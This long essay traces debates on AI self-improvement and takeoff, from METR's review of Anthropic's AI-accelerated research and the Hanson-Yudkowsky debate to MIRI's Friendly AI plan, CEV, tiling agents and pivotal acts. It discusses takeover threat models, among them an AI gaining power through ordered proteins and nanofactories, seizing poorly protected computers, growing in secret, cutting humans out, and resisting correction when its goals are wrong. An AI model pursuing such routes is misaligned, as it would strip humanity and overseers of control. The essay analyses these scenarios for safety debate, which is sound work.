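Outsiders can't check how METR weighed these possibilities, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how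 much, and he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

### Why employees report much larger gains

Anthropic's employees report far larger speedups than METR found. In March 2026, 130 research staff gave a median estimate that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated their gain at about 12 times in informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

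METR regarded the October polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and one person's gain differs from the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. The same review pointed out that research could speed up substantially well before AI automated all of it, a possibility METR thought Anthropic's risk assessment had missed.

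Experiments can instead underestimate how much AI helps. METR (2026) tried to measure this for software developers, but its study missed many of the tasks where developers expected AI to help most, and probably many of the developers keenest to use it. METR concluded that its estimate was likely a lower bound.

But even if a twelvefold gain for individuals is real, it could still only double the overall pace. This would happen if AI made a little over half of the process 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. If half of the process stayed the same, even infinitely fast AI could only double the pace. Further gains would have to come from speeding up the parts that AI doesn't yet speed up, such as choosing problems or waiting for experiments.

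### Whether the speedup can sustain itself

A doubled pace also doesn't show that the loop could keep accelerating on its own. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each additional point on the capabilities index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. As an illustration, if each point takes 15 percent more research than the last, the eleventh takes about four times as much as the first. If AI adds only 9 percent to productivity per point, which is their rough estimate, researchers are by then 2.4 times as productive, so the eleventh point takes about 1.7 times as long as the first unless the company adds people or chips.

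Companies have been adding both, so progress can speed up for as long as they continue, even if the contribution from AI is too weak to sustain the acceleration on its own. The 9 percent estimate also predates METR's assessment, so it may be out of date.

### Thousands of agents and a shortage of attention

The seed AI of the 2000s was one program improving its own code. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time. Staff share the work, assign many of the tasks and review the results. When Yudkowsky dismissed Engelbart's computer mouse, he counted only gains that people could reinvest in better tools. Anthropic's arrangement already meets that condition in one respect, because the company reinvests Claude's work directly in building the next Claude. The arrangement also comes close to the last stage on Yudkowsky's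 2002 list, in which the AI and its programmers make the same kinds of improvements but the programmers are still better at it.

Human attention is now one of the scarcest resources in this loop. Anthropic's agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The share of sessions that staff spend setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. An agent that never had to wait could work up to five times as long in a session of the same length, so greater autonomy might speed up research even if the models got no smarter.

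But those agents would also need chips for their experiments. In August, OpenAI required researchers to use more secure facilities for work on its Astra model. In the training and experiments OpenAI analyzed, the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59 percent over the following week. About 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models, so researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips. Anthropic similarly reports that AI has helped its staff come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

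Training also still slows the loop. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models. One finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. A new model every month or two is a fast pace for the industry, though some of the work on these models may have overlapped. A seed AI, by contrast, was supposed to try a change to itself and see the result almost at once.

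Fitting ten years of progress at the old pace into one month would take a 120-fold acceleration, and METR found a roughly twofold one. Its researchers saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. They were not confident in this, because their view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment as Anthropic gave them more detailed information.

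## Why one project was expected to end up with all the power

Suppose AI research speeds itself up until machines far surpass people. The gains could still spread through a whole industry, as gains in computing did for decades. In the 2000s picture they all went to one project, and Yudkowsky considered its power over the world unavoidable. But self-improvement alone doesn't lead to a single winner. The conclusion needs five premises:

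1. The leading project is weeks or months ahead of the next one.
2. Once the AI starts improving itself, it gets from roughly human level to superintelligence in less time than that.
3. Rivals can't copy, buy or steal the improvements.
4. The AI can quickly turn its intelligence into physical power.
5. The leader uses that power before anyone else can respond.

A single winner was "inevitable" only if all five premises were true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, the chance of all five would be about 33 percent. Yudkowsky had several separate reasons to expect a sudden jump, any one of which would have been enough. Those reasons support premise 2, and a very fast jump also makes premises 1, 3 and 5 easier to satisfy, because it leaves rivals little time to catch up. But speed doesn't produce a single winner if every project gets each improvement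 as it appears, or if the AI can't act on the physical world.

A takeoff is "local" if its gains stay inside one project. By 2013 Yudkowsky treated whether a takeoff would be local or involve the whole economy as a separate question from what it takes to start one. *New report*, a forum post outlining his paper on the returns to self-improvement, lists the two questions separately.

### Singletons and decisive advantages

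Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, called this end state a singleton, meaning a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world government with its own army or a superintelligence that nobody could resist, so the term doesn't imply tyranny or a machine.

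Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* added the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The holder might not use it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to set up a world government. Bostrom thought an AI would be less likely to hold back, since it might not share the internal disagreements and aversion to risk that restrain human governments. He also thought a faster takeoff made a single winner more likely. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second has begun, whereas several projects could go through a takeoff of many years at the same time.

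Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in the 2008 debate. In his post *Singletons Rule OK*, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he called a technology "winner-take-all" if it tends to give one party the option of becoming a singleton. Whether that party takes the option depends on its goals. An AI that doesn't care about people, and values trading with them at 10 and taking their resources at 1,000, will take the resources.

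A day before that post, Yudkowsky had described three ways technology might develop in a comment to Hanson. Progress could be so smooth that nobody comes to dominate, even if nobody shares their discoveries. It could be steeper, so that a project pulls ahead if it keeps its discoveries to itself but not if everyone shares. Or it could contain cliffs, where one more discovery lets a project take over the world even if everyone had shared everything until the day before. He thought nanotechnology was probably steep and AI had cliffs.

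Hanson replied that people can see any technology as winner-take-all if they expect others to see it that way. A country that believes its rival will never share has a reason not to share either, which starts the race both feared. Yudkowsky had already accepted that this could happen on a steep path, but he thought that on a path with cliffs the danger exists whatever people believe. Hanson asked what made AI so different from every earlier technology, and for most of the debate he complained that he had not yet heard the argument.

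### What a six-month lead is worth

Hanson found it hardest to accept that an AI could grow so quickly compared with the lead times between teams and the time others need to react. The more an AI can grow in that time, the larger the advantage a lead gives.

If two projects follow the same path six months apart and capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower, because half a doubling multiplies capability by the square root of 2. If capability doubles every month, the leader is six doublings ahead, or 64 times as capable. A six-year lead with yearly doublings would also make it 64 times as capable. In each case, the ratio stays constant for as long as the growth continues.

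If growth is hyperbolic, as in Solomonoff's equations, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows even if the leader stays six months ahead. Capability is then proportional to 1 divided by the time left until it would become infinite. When the leader has a year left, the follower has 18 months, so the leader is only 1.5 times as capable. When the leader has one month left, the follower has seven, and the ratio is 7. With a quarter of a month left, the ratio is 25. A six-month lead that hardly mattered with a year left now separates a superior system from an inferior one, although the follower has not slowed down.

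The economist Bryan Caplan, who sided with Hanson at Econlib (2013), argued that self-reinforcing processes in the real world always level off. A reader correctly answered that they might level off far above human level. But if both projects face the same limit, the follower reaches it six months after the leader, and the leader loses its advantage unless it has used those six months to stop its rival.

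A project can also be ahead of each rival but behind all of them combined. Suppose there are a hundred followers, each six months behind. With monthly doublings, the leader has 64 units of capability for every 100 the followers have in total, and this ratio stays constant. With hyperbolic growth, the leader overtakes the whole group only in the last two days before its curve reaches infinity. The followers may not manage to work together, though, and their capabilities may not add up this neatly, just as a hundred mediocre chess players voting on each move don't play as well as a grandmaster.

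Hanson measured capability as something like economic output. By that measure, a machine that could take over a world of nearly 10^10 people would have to be about ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more capable than one person, and it would start well below one person. He estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required capability to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude, or more than sixty doublings, in about a week. Each doubling would have to take less than three hours. At one doubling a month, the same growth would take over five years.

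Yudkowsky thought this misdescribed his view. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude until it could develop nanotechnology, and more growth after that. The growth before nanotechnology amounts to about 7 to 20 doublings, far fewer than sixty. In this version, the AI itself only has to become good enough at research to invent something that outproduces humanity.

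### Nanotechnology as the route to power

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which tiny machines would build things from individual atoms and molecules and could also build more such machines. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could start by ordering custom proteins online, from laboratories that deliver within 72 hours, and use them to build its first tools.

Nanotechnology was attractive because it would free a project from its suppliers. Engelbart could improve his software, but he had to buy his chips and electricity from companies whose progress he didn't control. A molecular factory that could build solar cells and copies of itself would need little from anyone, so each improvement could feed directly into the next. Yudkowsky guessed that nobody could have used a modern computer to take over the world in 1950, because there were no factories to make more of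 them, but that a nanofactory with a library of finished designs might have been enough to do it.

He didn't think nanotechnology alone would produce a single winner. If one of a hundred groups built self-copying machines a week before the others, its machines might have time to spread across the Earth. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, had calculated that some kinds could do so in two days. But the group would still need time to design weapons and a means of governing people. The machines would also arrive in stages. A country whose machines could make 99 percent of their own parts would face rivals whose machines could make 90 percent, and those rivals would still have nuclear missiles.

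Yudkowsky thought engineering difficulties were the main reason to expect a gradual path. He thought Drexler had been careful everywhere except in assuming that broken parts fail immediately, visibly and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer and still spend enormous effort finding mistakes.

Very fast minds would remove that delay. Yudkowsky illustrated this with emulations, or "ems", which are simulations of human brains on computers. Suppose nanotechnology already exists, and one country gets working ems a day before anyone else. If the ems run at 10,000 times human speed, an hour gives them more than a year to think. They might use it to reach 100,000 times human speed, so that the next hour gives them over eleven years. Even without that speedup, the one-day lead would be worth 27 years of research. Yudkowsky used the example to show that races become less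 stable as projects come to produce everything they need for their own growth, though he didn't expect events to happen this way. He added that if the first ems ran at a hundredth of human speed because computers were still slow, nobody would gain a special advantage.

Hanson had criticized the assumption of self-sufficiency in a 1999 essay. He thought futurists kept imagining small groups that make everything for themselves, although modern wealth depends on trade. A self-contained molecular factory would have to handle quality control, waste and errors inside one device, which would itself require very advanced AI. Even full automation wouldn't require local production, since each group could automate one part and ship the results to the others.

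Yudkowsky pointed out that computers rarely sent difficult calculations to distant specialized machines, even though sending data cost almost nothing. This example is weaker now, because AI runs mostly on specialized processors in distant data centers, and making those processors takes suppliers in many countries.

Nobody has built a self-copying molecular factory, so the fourth premise is still a conjecture about what a much better engineer could do. An AI might instead gain power by breaking into computers, making money or persuading people. Those methods involve institutions that other people run, and others would have more chances to notice what the AI was doing.

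### Why the gains were supposed to stay local

Yudkowsky defended the third premise in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, another post in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, mainly by arguing that AIs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned. Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time. Even if both run the same program, each would form its own concept of the apple and build further thoughts on that concept, so their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. If the AIs had different designs, it would take an immense amount of work to let them exchange facts, let alone skills.

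He thought the state of the field in 2008 supported this. A developer could download a database of chess games, but there was no store of ready-made knowledge to plug into a new program. It was easier to give the program examples and let it learn from scratch. Cheaper computing would make relearning even more attractive than translating existing knowledge into a form the program could use.

The same barrier applies to improvements in an AI's code. An AI can change its own code much more easily than it can adapt the change for another AI with a different design. Some general algorithms would be worth selling, but a buyer would have to understand them well enough to build them into its own code. Yudkowsky reasoned that an AI with that much understanding could already do AI research, so its own takeoff should have begun by then. There would be little or no time when AIs were smart enough to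 trade improvements but not smart enough to take off.

He also did not expect a large economy of specialists, each at human level in one field. Human performance in a field such as biology relies on the whole brain, including the abilities to form hypotheses and plan over long periods. A machine with those abilities could learn many other jobs. He compared a human-level specialist to a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

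### Hanson's case for a shared takeoff

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are unusually good for improving each other. The company keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance, and why a small team with an AI should be more believable.

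Engelbart's group came closest to UberTool. The group was years ahead of its time, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved it. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of makers and users.

Hanson distinguished a system's architecture from its content. Architecture is the overall design, which is hard to change piece by piece. Content is everything modular, such as facts, routines and tricks for particular situations. If most of an AI's ability comes from content, projects with similar designs can exchange it, and the whole industry may grow very fast without any project leaving the others behind. To win, one project would need a rapid series of architectural insights. Twenty insights that each double a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a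 million, which Hanson called nowhere near enough. He saw no sign of such a series in AI research, only a few recycled ideas about architecture and systems with too little content.

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, Hanson used cities as his example. New York has badly placed roads and subways, and a planner could design a better city in the desert, but few people would move there because a city gets most of its value from its many people and the particular things they do. He compared the lone AI project to Captain Nemo, who invents submarines and undersea cities on an island with a few helpers. Hanson said this makes good fiction, but in reality no small, isolated group has ever outcompeted everyone else this way.

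Hanson also relied on three earlier jumps in the growth rate, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced nearly all their closest competitors. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking new land, and the other half from neighbors copying or intermarrying with them. Edinburgh gained something from industrializing early but never ruled the world, and the parts of northern Europe that came closer to doing so depended on each other. Hanson believed that winners took less each time because information leaked more easily.

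He thought the variety of AI designs would not last. New technologies usually begin with many incompatible versions and then settle on a few standards, and companies that keep to unusual standards lose customers. Researchers neglect compatibility because they want to publish papers, but commercial developers have customers to satisfy. A single winner would therefore require AI developers to share unusually little, despite having strong reasons to share.

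Hanson told the Jane Street audience that there was a small chance Yudkowsky was right about this scenario and that somebody should work on it. He still took it seriously enough to argue against it in a later book. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes the book's description of a small team with tiny resources that finds one big innovation in software architecture.

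### Yudkowsky's answers

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than the tone of their debate suggests. Hanson had listed conditions that widen the gap between the best competitor and the rest, such as unequal resources, earlier wins that make later ones easier, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. He also listed conditions that narrow it, such as leaks, shared standards and buying parts from each other. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. The two differed over how strongly each condition would apply to AI.

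Yudkowsky objected that the history of cities and companies can't show how much a better mental architecture helps, because all the competitors had the same basic brain, apart from people with brain damage or certain genetic conditions. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people, though some are smaller, yet no number of chimpanzees could do the work of one human scientist. He therefore compared AI to the rise of human intelligence rather than to farming or industry. The choice matters a great deal because the arrival of humans is the only case on Hanson's list where the winners took nearly everything.

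Yudkowsky argued from the genome that the architecture AI still lacked was small. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, and only some of the roughly 30,000 genes concern the brain. He said the brain's design could not contain a thousand deep insights, and guessed that AI was missing about ten. Hanson answered that a mind also needs the knowledge culture has accumulated, so a machine in a basement would start far behind civilization and stay there unless it could inherit what people know.

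Yudkowsky replied that a well-designed AI would need little data and could get it from its programmers and later from the internet. This weakens Hanson's argument considerably, because even if most ability consists of content, much human content is free to read, and a project can learn from all of it without publishing anything in return.

In the debate, Hanson expected a shift to much faster economic growth sometime within the next century, and he expected the shift to take several years. Yudkowsky understood him to expect many AIs with different specialties that trade knowledge and skills. Yudkowsky himself expected one general system to pull ahead of the rest. He said his analysis ruled out programmers smoothly improving an AI past the level of a very smart human without an intelligence explosion. He thought a smooth climb to average human ability was possible, but he would count it as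 partial evidence against his view.

Large language models fit neither prediction well. They are general systems, as Yudkowsky expected, and one model can write code, translate and explain biology. But they depend on an enormous amount of human content, as Hanson expected, although they learned it from raw text and not from hand-built stores like Cyc, which he had defended. Developers have also settled on similar designs. Moving a concept such as "apple" from inside one network to another is still hard, but a developer can train one model on another's written answers, so text serves as the common language that Yudkowsky thought they would lack.

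### When buying beats building

Benjamin Hoffman found a gap in the argument that exists regardless of who was right about architecture. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, he points out that self-improvement leads to a singleton only if it is the fastest way for an AI to improve. If an AI can improve faster by trading with others, its progress depends on that of the wider economy, and it has no reason to withdraw.

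Suppose a project working alone improves its AI by 10 percent a month, while its competitors share their work and improve theirs by 20 percent. After a year, the lone project's AI is 3.1 times as capable as before, and the others are 8.9 times as capable. The lone project falls behind even though its AI improves every month. If it joined the others and everyone improved by 30 percent a month, all their AIs would be 23 times as capable after a year, and none would be ahead.

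But the project might also use what the others share and keep its own discoveries secret. It would then improve by 30 percent a month while they improved by 20, and after a year it would be 2.6 times as capable. Yudkowsky raised this possibility when he wrote that a participant could leave a sharing agreement and continue to watch what the others published. Whether trade prevents a single winner therefore depends on whether the others can keep out those who don't contribute, for example by licensing improvements for a fee instead of publishing them. Hoffman similarly concludes that if algorithms are for sale, anyone can assemble a leading AI as soon as it is profitable, but if the best projects keep them secret, the leader may gain a large advantage.

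Hoffman also worked out how an AI should divide its effort if it can buy hardware but has to write its own software. Its capability rises with S^α × H^β, where S is the quality of its software, H is the amount of hardware, and α and β describe how much each contributes. The AI improves fastest if it spends α/(α + β) of its effort on software and the rest on earning money for hardware. If both matter equally, it spends half its effort on paid work. The split stays the same if hardware gets steadily cheaper or the AI's work becomes more valuable. But if investors pay for enough hardware, the AI can spend all its effort on its own software.

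Even a highly secretive AI in this model needs customers, investors and chip suppliers. Relying on them makes it harder for the AI to grow unnoticed, but it could still win because its software remains private. The model leaves out the possibility that the AI steals its hardware. Yudkowsky took that possibility seriously and noted that an AI which seized the world's poorly protected computers could then defend them against other AIs.

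### Who could respond in time

In the debate, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument didn't require a takeoff within a week and would still hold if it took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. This defense relies heavily on secrecy. If capability doubles every day, it grows by two to six orders of magnitude in one to three weeks, and few governments could agree on a response so quickly. If it doubles every month, the same growth takes 7 to 20 months, during which staff can leave, spies can copy files and rivals can make progress of their own.

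Governments might also act before the takeoff. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a technology to a private company. A singleton could still result, but a state would control it instead of the small team originally imagined. Hanson preferred arrangements that make winning less important. Projects could own shares in each other, exchange information, and carry insurance against harm from their AIs, which would give insurers a reason to demand tests.

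Hanson's arguments were about whether one project would leave the others behind. Yudkowsky thought people could lose power even if no project pulled ahead. A group of AIs might share every improvement with each other, but biological brains couldn't use those improvements, and people would become too slow and unreliable to be worth trading with. The AIs would then gain by agreeing to cut humans out of their legal system.

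Hanson disagreed, arguing that AIs would need property rights and contracts to keep peace with each other, and that taking everything from one group would threaten the institutions that protect the rest. But many countries protected their citizens' property rights while taking land from native peoples or allowing slavery. So although spreading the gains among many projects makes a single winner less likely, it doesn't ensure that people keep a share of the power.

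## The plan to build the first superintelligence and make it friendly

If one project will decide the future, the most important questions are who runs it and what goals they give their AI. Yudkowsky expected the result to be disastrous unless somebody prepared. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a summary of his position from the 2008 debate with Hanson, he wrote that a fast takeoff would by default produce an "unFriendly" AI. Friendly AI was his term for a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity and remain so as it rewrites itself. An unFriendly AI would be disastrous if it had goals incompatible with human survival and enough power to pursue them, even if it hated nobody.

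People who accepted this could try to build the first superintelligence themselves, or they could work out the right goals for it and hope that whoever built it would adopt them. Laws and public debate seemed much less useful, since a takeoff lasting weeks would leave no time for either. The Singularity Institute set out to build the first superintelligence itself.

### From hurrying AI to making it friendly

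Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its stated mission was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. The institute's later statements of its aims help to date each change of direction. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), a critical retrospective on the institute's strategy, collected these statements using an AI research tool.

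The plan's first aim was to build a superintelligence quickly. In a 1999 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of survival, because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and possibly as early as 2003. He thought a superintelligence could prevent that war, so every year of delay was dangerous. The institute guessed on its website in October 2000 that its AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2024 account of its history, it wrote that it had originally tried to speed up AI because it assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality.

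In the same account, the first change came around 2003. Yudkowsky had been writing about how to make an AI friendly since 2001, but he had now stopped expecting a sufficiently intelligent AI to become moral on its own, and he saw its goals as a separate and difficult problem. Haste therefore became a danger, because a team in a hurry is more likely to get the goals wrong. The institute still believed it was in a race to finish before somebody else built an AI without solving the problem.

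By 2007 the institute described its mission as developing safe, stable and self-modifying general AI. In 2010 it added the broader aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technologies. It still planned to build the AI itself. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said his job was first to figure out how to build a Friendly AI and then to build one. He summed up the institute's reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

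In 2013 the institute took the name MIRI, gave up its annual conference and its courses in rational thinking, and turned to mathematical research on Friendly AI. Its new bylaws committed it to research, raising awareness and giving advice, and to building a smarter-than-human AI only "as necessary". Luke Muehlhauser, its director, hoped this would never be necessary. Yudkowsky sounded more determined that October. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the record of a meeting with a potential funder, he said that the rest of the world was neglecting the problem and would probably continue to, so MIRI should "just go do it". He added that the work didn't have to happen at MIRI itself, but he had little hope that MIRI could approach an unrelated AI project decades later and persuade it to use finished safety results.

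MIRI's supporters also had a psychological reason for wanting researchers who meant to build the AI themselves. One of them argued in the online discussion *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* that people who see their duty as lecturing others are very unlikely to confront the hardest parts of the problem. The same supporter would still consider the work worthwhile if another group picked it up after MIRI closed. A critic replied that neither point explained how MIRI's chance of solving an extremely hard problem before anyone else made a fatal mistake could rise from very low to "medium".

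### Whose values the AI should have

A team that plans to give one AI power over everybody has to choose that AI's goals. If the programmers wrote in their own values, they would make their moral mistakes permanent, and everyone who disagreed would have a reason to stop them. In a 2004 paper, Yudkowsky instead proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which the AI would work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, and act on that.

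He explained "volition" with the example of a diamond in one of two boxes. Someone who wants the diamond and wrongly believes it is in box A will choose box A, but in another sense wants box B. "Extrapolated" means the AI works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. "Coherent" means it acts only where these wishes agree.

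If nearly everyone would want to eliminate a disease after such reflection, the AI would eliminate it. But it would leave the choice of government to people if half would want a religious government and half a secular one. Yudkowsky also thought that stopping the AI from doing something should require less agreement than making it act.

Under this proposal, the programmers only need to describe a process for finding out what is right, without knowing the answer themselves. The process allows moral views to improve. A team in ancient Athens might have made slavery permanent by giving an AI the team's own values, but might have avoided this by asking what people would want after much more thought. Rival teams would also have less reason to fight over who finishes first, since they would all be launching the same AI.

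Nobody knows, however, whether people's wishes would converge. If a person's conclusions depend on which arguments they hear first, the same person has many possible extrapolations, and the programmers must choose among them. They must also decide whether to count children, future people or animals. CEV therefore reduces the programmers' control over the future but doesn't eliminate it. The programmers would also have to get a superintelligence to pursue CEV reliably before anyone could find out what it implies, because only a very capable AI could predict what billions of people would want after long reflection.

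### Goals that survive rewriting

Giving a seed AI good goals is not enough if it loses them while rewriting itself. Suppose each rewrite has a 0.1 percent chance of damaging those goals. They would then have a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Even very careful testing of each change looks inadequate for an AI that rewrites itself constantly, so MIRI wanted to know whether an AI could prove that its successor would keep its goals.

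In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff called an agent "tiling" if it approves of building a successor with the same design, which approves of building another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor. They found that an agent that relies on proof has difficulty approving even a successor with its own design.

Take an agent that reasons in a formal system T and performs an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The argument in favor looks simple:

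1. The successor performs an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore every action the successor performs is safe.

The agent cannot prove step 2. According to Löb's theorem, if T proves the sentence "if T proves P, then P is true", T also proves P. Let P be 0 = 1. If T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore can't show that all its proofs are trustworthy, and the agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. The agent could still prove that one particular action is safe, but it would build a smarter successor to find actions that it can't think of in advance.

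The agent could instead use T plus the assumption that T is reliable, and build a successor that uses only T. That successor would lack the assumption it needs to approve another successor like itself. An agent that starts with a stack of 100 such assumptions can approve a line of 100 successors, each with one fewer than the last, but the final successor cannot approve another. The paper offers several partial ways around this obstacle but does not present any as a full solution.

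The theorem restricts only agents that demand proof, and developers today don't choose new models by proving theorems about them. The research still addressed a real difficulty, because anyone who hands control to a more capable system has to trust decisions they can't check individually, and tests of the weaker system may not show how the stronger one will behave.

### Getting it right the first time

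Programmers usually find their mistakes by running a program and watching it fail. Yudkowsky thought this method would not work for a superintelligence, because an AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to prevent anyone from correcting it. He thought the team would therefore need a design that worked the first time they built a superintelligence.

Dai, a computer engineer known for his early work on digital money, doubted that a small team could ever be sure enough of its design. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), he pointed out that philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction but have fully solved almost no significant problem. He later gave the examples of Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which had once looked like complete accounts of how to reason but turned out to be incomplete. If MIRI's team came up with ideas of similar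 quality, it might have no way to tell that something was still missing.

Dai opens the same post by quoting an answer Carl Shulman had already suggested, which was that a good team would adopt very high standards of proof and recognize its own limits and biases. One of the main reasons to organize a small team was that it could stop and abandon a design it couldn't show to be safe. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire".

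What MIRI did later gives Shulman's prediction some support. In 2018 it began to keep most new research results secret by default. In December 2020 Soares, by then its head, announced that the research begun in 2017 had largely failed, and MIRI started looking for other plans. But this was an easy case, because the research never came close to a working AI, and a design that plainly doesn't work is much easier to abandon than one with a single hidden flaw. Dai considers it lucky that the research fell so far short. He thinks that if Yudkowsky's ideas had almost worked, there would have been a high chance of MIRI destroying the world.

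### A limited AI and a pivotal act

MIRI eventually scaled back its plan from a "sovereign", an AI that would act on its own judgment about what humanity wants, to a limited "task" AI that would do a particular job for its operators. The AI research tool traced the term "task" AI to June 2015, while one commenter remembered a deliberate switch around 2016. MIRI officially set out the plan in a November 2017 fundraising update, which called for a "minimal aligned AGI" (artificial general intelligence) with only the abilities needed to end the period of acute risk.

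The operators would use the AI for a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AI. MIRI's examples included uploading human minds to computers and running them faster, and designing nanotechnology that would make other protective measures possible. The best-known example is melting every graphics processor in the world, although Dai notes that this was not the act Yudkowsky had in mind. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalls suggesting that the operators could use an AI to earn billions of dollars. Her colleagues told her that the act had to be much bigger.

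A limited AI looked easier to build because it wouldn't need to understand human values in full. After the pivotal act, people could take their time over the original problem of making a superintelligence friendly. One commenter expected a team of uploaded researchers to then solve that problem properly and start the intelligence explosion.

The new plan still depended on a fast, local takeoff. Restrictions make an AI less capable, so a project can accept many restrictions and stay ahead only if it has a large lead. If the restrictions halve its AI's capability, a project with a six-month lead falls behind when AI capability doubles every year, but keeps a 32-fold advantage, down from 64-fold, when capability doubles every month. Taylor remembers that MIRI's researchers thought a limited AI would not have to be competitive because they expected such a large gap.

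The plan also brought back the problem of power that CEV was supposed to reduce. An AI that follows humanity's considered wishes gives its programmers special power mainly while they are building it, but an AI that takes orders gives its operators power for as long as they use it. MIRI acknowledged in its article on task AIs that the temptation of this power was their obvious disadvantage. Dai added that he could see no task that would achieve the plan's purpose. He expected that if an AI destroyed all the graphics processors, people would start making new ones the next day.

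### Kulveit's case against pivotal acts

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people would think more clearly about the risk if they dropped the term "pivotal act". He objected that it draws a sharp line between actions that save the world and actions that don't, when actions differ by degree. He thought this line encouraged people to invent heroic interventions, such as nanobots that destroy chips, which replace a vague problem with a clear but harder one. He also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts in the past three billion years.

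Kulveit used a nuclear power plant to illustrate how to make complex systems safe. Armed officers who stormed the control room at Chernobyl and shut down the reactor would have prevented the disaster, but most of a plant's safety comes from many measures at different points, which keep one failure from leading to the next. For AI, he suggested looking for forces that push developers toward safety, such as profit, culture or the usefulness of safety tools. For example, developers may come to want well-behaved systems because those systems perform better. He did not claim that these forces would be enough.

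A defender of pivotal acts replied that analogies with complex systems leave out nearly everything people know about AI. The defender argued that if AGI destroys the world by default, somebody has to do something specific to prevent it, because no gradual process will lead to a good future on its own. The absence of pivotal acts in the past proves little, since AGI would be unlike anything before it. Another participant was willing to give up the term "pivotal act" but wanted to keep asking how the dangerous period ends. Many plans sound helpful but wouldn't end it even if people carried out all of them.

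The disagreement is partly about whether safety measures fail independently. If ten measures each stop half of all dangerous failures, and the measures fail for unrelated reasons, only about one failure in a thousand gets past all ten. But a superintelligence that can outwit one group of people can probably outwit the others too, and then ten measures may be little better than one. Kulveit's approach also needs time for developers to run into small failures and learn from them, so it is more promising the slower the takeoff is. The case for a single decisive act, by contrast, relies on a sudden takeoff.

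### What self-improvement was for

Critics later asked why MIRI had spent so much time on self-improvement. Soares and Bensinger reply in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022) that the critics have forgotten who MIRI was arguing with. Around 2008, many people thought that human-level AI was impossible or would never exceed people by much. MIRI was also responding to Kurzweil, who predicted smooth progress, and to Hanson, who doubted there would be a single winner. According to Soares and Bensinger, self-improvement was an argument that AI would far surpass people, and that was the important conclusion, not that the first such AI would be a seed AI.

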